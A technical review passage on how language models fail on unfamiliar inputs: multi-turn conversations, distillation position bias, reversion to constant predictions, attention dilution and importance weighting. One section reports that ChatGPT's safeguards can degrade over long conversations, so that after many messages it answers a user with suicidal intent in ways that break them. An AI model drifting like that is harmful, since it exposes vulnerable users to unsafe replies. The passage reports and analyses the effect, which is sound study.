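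The average difference was largest at the start of the response, shrank towards the middle and rose slightly at the end. Individual responses varied a lot, with large differences scattered throughout. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, changed predictions much more broadly but also had its largest effect near the start.

The changed predictions are few, but they affect accuracy. Replacing a small fraction of tokens with the trained model's choices while the original model was writing raised accuracy towards the trained model's level. Inserting a similarly small number of the original model's choices into the trained model's responses removed the gain.

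A shortage of training at later positions is unlikely to explain this pattern, because the standard version of this training gives every token in a response the same credit for the final reward. The team instead links the early changes to decisions about how to approach the problem, and the late ones to formatting and ending the answer, so content explains the pattern better than position does. The comparison itself may add to the pattern, because the original model reads an opening that the trained model wrote. Once that opening has set the approach, both models may continue in much the same way.

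On-policy distillation does give weaker training at later positions. In this method, a small student model writes answers, and a stronger teacher model supplies probabilities for every token. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. Training on only the first 30% of each answer worked about as well as training on all of it, while training on only the last 30% taught the student very little.

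The reason seems to be that the teacher has to continue from the student's text. In the study, both models finished answers that the student had begun. The longer the student's part was, the closer the teacher's accuracy came to the student's. The study attributes this to the student's text being out-of-distribution for the teacher, which would be a new form of exposure bias, caused by another model's mistakes. But a bad start also makes an answer harder to finish correctly, even when the text is familiar, and the test can't separate these two effects.

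The researchers then gave more weight to tokens that came before the two models had disagreed much. Let *A*ₖ be the logarithm of the teacher's probability for token *k* minus that of the student's. In an answer of *T* tokens, token *t* gets the weight

1 + 0.5 × (1 − Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ |*A*ₖ| / Σₖ₍ₖ<*T*₎ |*A*ₖ|),

which falls from 1.5 at the first token to 1 at the last. It falls early in answers where the models soon disagree and late in the others.

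On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, these weights improved the student's score by 5.6 points over ordinary distillation. A weight that fell steadily with position gained 0.7 points, and a hand-designed schedule gained 1.5. This suggests that accumulated content is a better explanation than position. The size of the gain is uncertain because the study lists Qwen3-0.6B as the student but reports a baseline of 43.3, far above the 17 to 18 points this student reaches in the main results. There, the new weights added only 1.5 to 1.9 points.

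### Conversations that reveal a task in pieces

In a conversation, a model's earlier replies become part of its input. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how this affects accuracy. They took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code or solving word problems and split each into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per message. For example, the user might first ask how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, and later mention how many snowballs he needs and how fast they melt.

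All 15 models did worse when the instruction was split across several messages than when they got it all at once, by 39% on average. Putting the same pieces into a single message preserved 95.1% of the original performance, so splitting the instruction had lost little information. The models also kept most of their ability, since their scores in the best tenth of runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled.

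GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini already did worse in two-turn conversations, so late positions can't be the main cause. Laban and Hayashi found that models often answered too soon, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on those first attempts after the user had supplied the missing facts. The models also gave too little weight to the middle turns.

A further test supports accumulated content as the explanation. On four of the tasks, the simulated user repeated all the pieces in a final message. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it had scored 90.9 when the first message contained all the same pieces. The earlier conversation therefore lowered its score by about 14 points, even when all the information was in one place. For GPT-4o-mini, the drop was about 18 points.

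Reasoning before answering solved self-conditioning but not this problem. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 kept only 64% and 61% of their single-message performance. In the running-total task, a model could ignore its own earlier answers and recalculate from the user's words. In the multi-message conversations, the reasoning models' replies were 33% longer than those of other models, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. The models could then confuse them with the user's requests.

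Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute models' worse performance over a conversation to a gap between what users mean and what models understand, not to a loss of capability. They report that a method aimed at this gap made the decline much smaller. This is compatible with the finding about early assumptions, since a model that guesses the user's meaning too soon will build on the wrong guess.

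Training can remove most of the loss in performance. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained each model to respond to a task given in pieces as it did when given the full instruction. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. A lack of training conversations that begin with incomplete instructions may therefore have contributed to the loss, though successful training doesn't prove it. Such conversations need not be long.

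### Safeguards in long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, the model might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that violates the safeguards after many more messages. The statement gives no figures for how often this happened or at what length.

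OpenAI's later updates report progress but don't isolate the effect of conversation length. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80% across sensitive conversations in general. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates for cases where signs of risk emerge gradually. Length may not be the only difficulty in such cases, because the individual messages may not look alarming.

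Both scarce training data and accumulated content could explain the weakness. OpenAI describes short exchanges as the common case, so safety training may have contained few long ones. A long conversation also fills the input with the model's earlier replies, and a model that tends to continue the pattern of its own answers could drift further from its safeguards with each one. Researchers could separate the two explanations by making the same request after long, harmless conversations and after equally long ones in which the model's replies had already begun to depart from its safeguards. The best evidence for scarce data comes from long autonomous tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that models remembered instructions less well over long runs and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer.

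## How these failures compare with those of other deep networks

Image classifiers and other deep networks also make mistakes on inputs unlike their training data. A common belief is that these mistakes are erratic and highly confident. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more regular pattern. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions often approached a constant. That constant was close to the best prediction a network could make without using the input at all, which they call the optimal constant solution. For training answers *y*₁ to *y*ₙ and a loss function ℓ, it is the value *f* that minimises

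(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*, *y*ᵢ).

This formula does not include the inputs. The solution is the average training answer for squared error, and the share of each answer in the training data for cross-entropy, the loss that language models use. A classifier trained on 90 pictures of cats and 10 of dogs would therefore drift towards "90% cat, 10% dog" as the pictures became less like those it was trained on.

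### Eight datasets and a score for unfamiliarity

The team trained convolutional networks on seven image datasets and a small transformer, DistilBERT, on one dataset of Amazon reviews. The test inputs included corrupted photographs, sketches of objects the networks had been trained to recognise in photographs, skin images from patients in other countries, and reviews by other customers.

The researchers measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a simple classifier to distinguish test inputs from training inputs. The score was the average probability the classifier gave to the right answer on test inputs, so 0.5 means it couldn't tell the two sets apart and 1 means it always could. As the score rose, the network's predictions moved closer to the optimal constant. This trend was fairly consistent across datasets, loss functions and architectures.

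The score measures how easy two datasets are to tell apart, which can differ from how hard the new one is. Kang and colleagues point out that a test set consisting of one recognisable part of the training data would score high, although the network would handle it well. The text result has another weakness, because the team strengthened the shift by keeping only those new reviews that the model had misclassified. Models tend to be less certain when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have moved the predictions towards the constant.

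The proposed mechanism is that unfamiliar inputs produce weak signals. Each layer multiplies its input features by a weight matrix and adds a fixed bias. After training, the matrix responds strongly only to the few directions that training inputs produce. Features of unfamiliar inputs only partly align with those directions, so the products shrink, increasingly so in later layers. The biases stay the same, so they come to dominate the output. When the researchers set the signal at a late layer to zero, the biases alone gave an output close to the optimal constant.

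Some of the networks also output a variance as a measure of uncertainty, and this variance rose on unfamiliar inputs. That counts against the simpler explanation that networks just output smaller numbers on such inputs.

The pattern had exceptions. Adversarial images, which are altered to fool a network, produced larger features than ordinary images and moved predictions away from the constant. When a network estimated people's ages from photographs, its predictions drifted towards the constant if the pictures were blurred, but rose higher and higher when the team added impulse noise.

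Some networks don't approach a constant. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, consider a small network trained to output *x*² for *x* between −3 and 3. Its ReLU units make its output piecewise linear, so beyond 3 it continues along its last straight line, roughly 6*x* − 9. At *x* = 6 this gives 27 instead of 36, and the gap keeps growing. They attribute the difference to softmax outputs, normalisation layers and high-dimensional inputs, which restrain the networks that do approach a constant. Language models have all three, so they are a plausible place to look for outputs that approach a constant.

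### What language models fall back on

For next-token prediction, the optimal constant prediction is each token's frequency in the training data. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared these frequencies with the predictions of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The less certain the model was, the closer its predictions were to the token frequencies.

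They also found individual neurons that move predictions towards or away from token frequencies. One moves predictions closer to them by suppressing common tokens, which the model on average favours even more than their frequency warrants. Training seems to have built a mechanism for hedging, so shrinking features are not the only way a model can reach the constant prediction. The researchers used ordinary text, though, and a model can be uncertain about familiar text.

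*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) reports a test that comes closer to the original hypothesis and changes it. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave its right answer a low probability. In one training set, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while half the unfamiliar questions had the answer B and half C. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions approached half B and half C, as in the unfamiliar training questions, rather than the average over the whole training set, which would have given A and D some probability.

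The fallback therefore came from the hard examples in the training data. The researchers' explanation is that a model which can't learn the individual answers to unfamiliar questions can still reduce its loss by learning a good blind guess for them. Similarly, when the team labelled unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know" in the training data, the model gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. Assigning the same number of these labels without regard to familiarity did not have this effect. If length works the same way, a model's fallback on very long inputs would depend on the few long examples in its training data, but these experiments did not vary length.

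A model that falls back on a guess should be uncertain, but many failures occur without high uncertainty. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) measured the entropy of predictions, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. On a set of Python exercises, the average entropy of the model OpenCoder was only slightly higher for wrong programs than for right ones, and many wrong programs had low entropy throughout. The exercises may have been familiar to the model, so this result doesn't refute the hypothesis, but it makes entropy a poor way to detect failures.

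The size of a model's features isn't a reliable sign of unfamiliar data either. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (2026) treated ordinary tweets as the familiar data and tested whether a radius-based score on a language model's features would flag ironic ones. Given one tweet of each kind, the score rated the ironic one as more unusual only 43.5% of the time, which is below chance. A linear classifier trained on labels reached 61.4% with the same features, so they did contain information about irony. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) had more success with internal features that play a causal role in a task, which were better than other features at predicting whether answers to altered prompts would be right.

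### Whether long inputs have the same effect

The original study did not test longer inputs in any of its eight datasets, so it does not show whether length alone pushes predictions towards a constant. Attention dilution is the closest parallel. As a head spreads its weight over more tokens, its output approaches the plain average of their value vectors. The earlier variance measurements showed that the output also varies less from one input to the next.

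Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that every softmax head in a transformer with a finite vocabulary must eventually spread out in this way. If a head's highest and lowest scores differ by δ, no token among *n* can get more than e^δ/*n* of the weight. They measured δ in Gemma 2B on about 4,000 tokens of code and found an average of 5.69 and a maximum of 14.78. At that length, a head with the average gap can give no single token more than about 7% of the weight. For the head with the largest gap, the formula sets no limit until the input passes 2.6 million tokens, so some heads can stay sharp at much greater lengths than others.

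Even a fully blurred head differs from a network that has reverted to the optimal constant, because its output still depends on which tokens the input contains. Its average over a French novel, for example, differs from its average over a Python file. The proof also doesn't show that later layers turn this average into the optimal constant. The residual connections preserve a copy of the last token, so the model could still use it to make predictions.

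The simplified attention layer of Du, Huang and colleagues always outputs 5.5, which is an optimal constant, but it also does this at lengths seen in training.

In other failures on long sequences, the outputs change with the input but follow the wrong rule, rather than resembling a constant. In the one-layer copying experiment, heads with learned absolute position vectors fixed on a wrong position. The models fine-tuned on two-step problems wrote out both steps when a question needed only one.

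It can be hard to tell a head whose attention is diluted from one fixed on a single position. In the two-layer model of *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, the average attention with learned absolute vectors, plotted by distance, smeared out at 48 tokens. Dilution could produce this pattern, but so could a head fixed on position 8, because its distance from the current token varies, from 12 places at token 20 to 32 at token 40, and the plot averages over tokens.

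### Twenty equally likely tokens

The loss can separate the two failures when accuracy can't. The following hypothetical calculation compares two models that can no longer identify the right answer, which is one of 20 equally likely tokens, as in the copying experiment.

One model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the best constant prediction for this task. It is right 5% of the time, and its loss is always ln 20, or 3.00 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms).

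The other copies an unrelated token and gives it a probability of 0.9. The remaining 0.1 is spread over the other 19 tokens, or about 0.0053 each. The copied token happens to be the right one 5% of the time, so accuracy is again 5%. The loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 when the copy is right and −ln(0.1/19) = 5.247 when it is wrong, which gives an average of

0.05 × 0.105 + 0.95 × 5.247 = 4.99 nats.

In a task like this, a model whose average loss is clearly above 3.00 would do better by ignoring its input, so it can't have reverted to the optimal constant prediction. This test only works for confident mistakes. With a confidence of 0.3 instead of 0.9, the average loss is 3.20, which a noisy measurement might not distinguish from the loss of a uniform guess.

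Researchers have to measure the loss on the tokens where the model could fail, because an average over a long output can hide the mistake. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove that if a common kind of transformer confidently copies every opening stretch of some endless string of zeros and ones, it will copy some other long strings wrongly at almost the same average loss. For example, a model that confidently copies a long run of zeros will also write a zero where the last digit should be a one. If it gave the right digit a probability of 1%, the loss on that digit is 4.6 nats, but this raises the average over 1,000 digits by only 0.005.

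Loss is also a poor guide for choosing between models on unfamiliar lengths. The same team trained a transformer on parity with strings of up to 16 bits and saved it every 100 steps. At trained lengths, the versions with lower loss were nearly always more accurate (the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.94). At 128 bits the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the worst losses. It was also among the most confident, so each of its mistakes added a lot to its loss.

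### Shortcuts and other structured mistakes

Confident mistakes often come from shortcut learning, as in the search models trained only on early answers. The age-estimating network may be another case. Kang and colleagues suspect that it used uneven skin texture as a sign of wrinkles, so noise made every face look older.

If that is right, it explains why noise and blur had opposite effects. Blur removes the texture and leaves the network with little evidence to use, while noise supplies more of the cue than any real face has. The effect of an unfamiliar input therefore depends on whether it weakens the features a network relies on or triggers them for the wrong reason. The search models behaved like the network given noise, because they could still match the opening of a document whether or not the opening contained the answer.

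Language models can also respond to unfamiliar text in ways that are wrong but fairly predictable. In an early study with small models, Bau and Andreas (2021), in *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?*, looked at contexts in which the last word doesn't fit, such as "After we ate the pizza, the pizza ate". They asked whether the next prediction would follow from the last word alone (a local cue, *p*_L) or from everything before it (a global cue, *p*_G). The best description was a blend of both, proportional to

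*p*_G^λ₁ · *p*_L^λ₂,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights between 0 and 1. Multiplying the probabilities favours words that are acceptable under both cues. Suppose the local cue gives three words probabilities of 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04, and the global cue gives them 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80. With both weights at 0.5, the middle word ends up with 31%, compared with 16% if the model simply averaged the two predictions.

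The blend held for recurrent networks and transformers in English, Finnish, Mandarin and artificial languages, though the balance between the cues varied. In some cases it predicted a model's behaviour nearly as well as a second network trained on the same data did. A model that had reverted to token frequencies would have ignored both cues. This suggests that a model with a short context is a more realistic baseline than a frequency table for failures late in a document. If distant context becomes unusable, the loss may rise only to that of the short-context model, which is far below that of the frequency table.

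A model's response to the same unfamiliar input can change during training. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) gave a small model the repeating pattern 0, 1, 2, which was extremely unlikely under its training distribution. At one stage of training, the model's prediction did not depend on the last symbol. At another, the model had learned to continue the pattern from the examples in its input, but further training on the same kind of data replaced this strategy with a different one. This resembles the decline in the model whose performance on long inputs peaked after a fraction of its training.

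### Constants that are not optimal

A model's predictions can also settle on a constant unrelated to the best guess it could make without seeing the input. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025, revised 2026) trained transformers to infer a function from examples in the input. In the simplest version, the function was a straight line *ax* + *b* with *a* and *b* between −1 and 1. The input listed several values of *x* with their results, followed by a new *x*. They tested the model on steeper and higher lines, which the examples still determined exactly.

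The table shows the average squared error. The training answers average zero, so zero is the best constant answer. The error from always answering zero is calculated from the range of *a* and *b*. Kernel ridge regression, a standard statistical method, used the same examples as the transformer.

| Range of *a* and *b* | Transformer | Always zero | Kernel ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 (as in training) | 0.000009 | 0.44 | 0.00002 |
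| −2 to 2 | 0.04 | 1.78 | 0.00009 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.62 | 4.00 | 0.0002 |
| −5 to 5 | 4.29 | 11.11 | 0.0007 |
| −10 to 10 | 27.06 | 44.44 | 0.0023 |

The transformer did far worse than the statistical method but better than the constant, so it had not reverted to zero. Its outputs had an upper and a lower limit, and when the new *x* was far enough outside the trained range, the prediction stayed at one of them whatever the examples showed.

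Naim and colleagues prove that normalising the final layer's output imposes such limits. The normalisation can't be the whole problem, because a model trained without it had an error of 35.98 in the last row. They also found that as the new *x* moved outside the trained range, attention in the first layer narrowed until only about 1.8 tokens effectively shared it. This is the opposite of dilution, but flattening the attention did not repair the model either.

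These models were small and the inputs were no longer than those in training, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of length. It does show that a flat output on unfamiliar inputs is not enough to establish reversion to the optimal constant, so one also has to check which constant the model outputs.

### Why weighting cannot fill an empty position

The weighting remedy for covariate shift, called importance weighting, follows from a single line of algebra. If inputs occur with probability *p*(*x*) in training and *q*(*x*) in use, and *L*(*x*) is the loss on input *x*, the average loss in use is

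Σ *q*(*x*) *L*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*x*) · [*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)] · *L*(*x*).

The right-hand side is an average over training inputs, so training on the weighted loss optimises the model for the inputs it will receive in use.

The price is noise. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 training examples come from late positions, but half the inputs in use do. Each late example then gets a weight of 50 and each early one a weight of about 0.5. A standard estimate of how many equally weighted examples would be as informative is

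(Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*²,

which comes to about 40. Ten late examples carry half the total weight, and any peculiarity they share counts 50 times as much as before. Milder weights avoid most of this. Zhu and colleagues gave tokens with long contexts only 15% more weight on average, and their models improved.

The loss-weighting method worked on contexts that were rare in training. It can't be applied to a position that never occurred, because there are no examples at that position to weight. The proof about untrained position vectors in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* holds under any weighting, because those vectors don't appear in any term of the weighted loss.

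A larger network wouldn't help by itself. In an example from Rocha and colleagues, a ReLU network can represent a sawtooth line with fifty teeth exactly, but if it trains on only three teeth, it has no data on where the other 47 are. The model needs either examples from the missing region, which random position numbers supply, or a design that carries the rule over from the trained region, such as RoPE.
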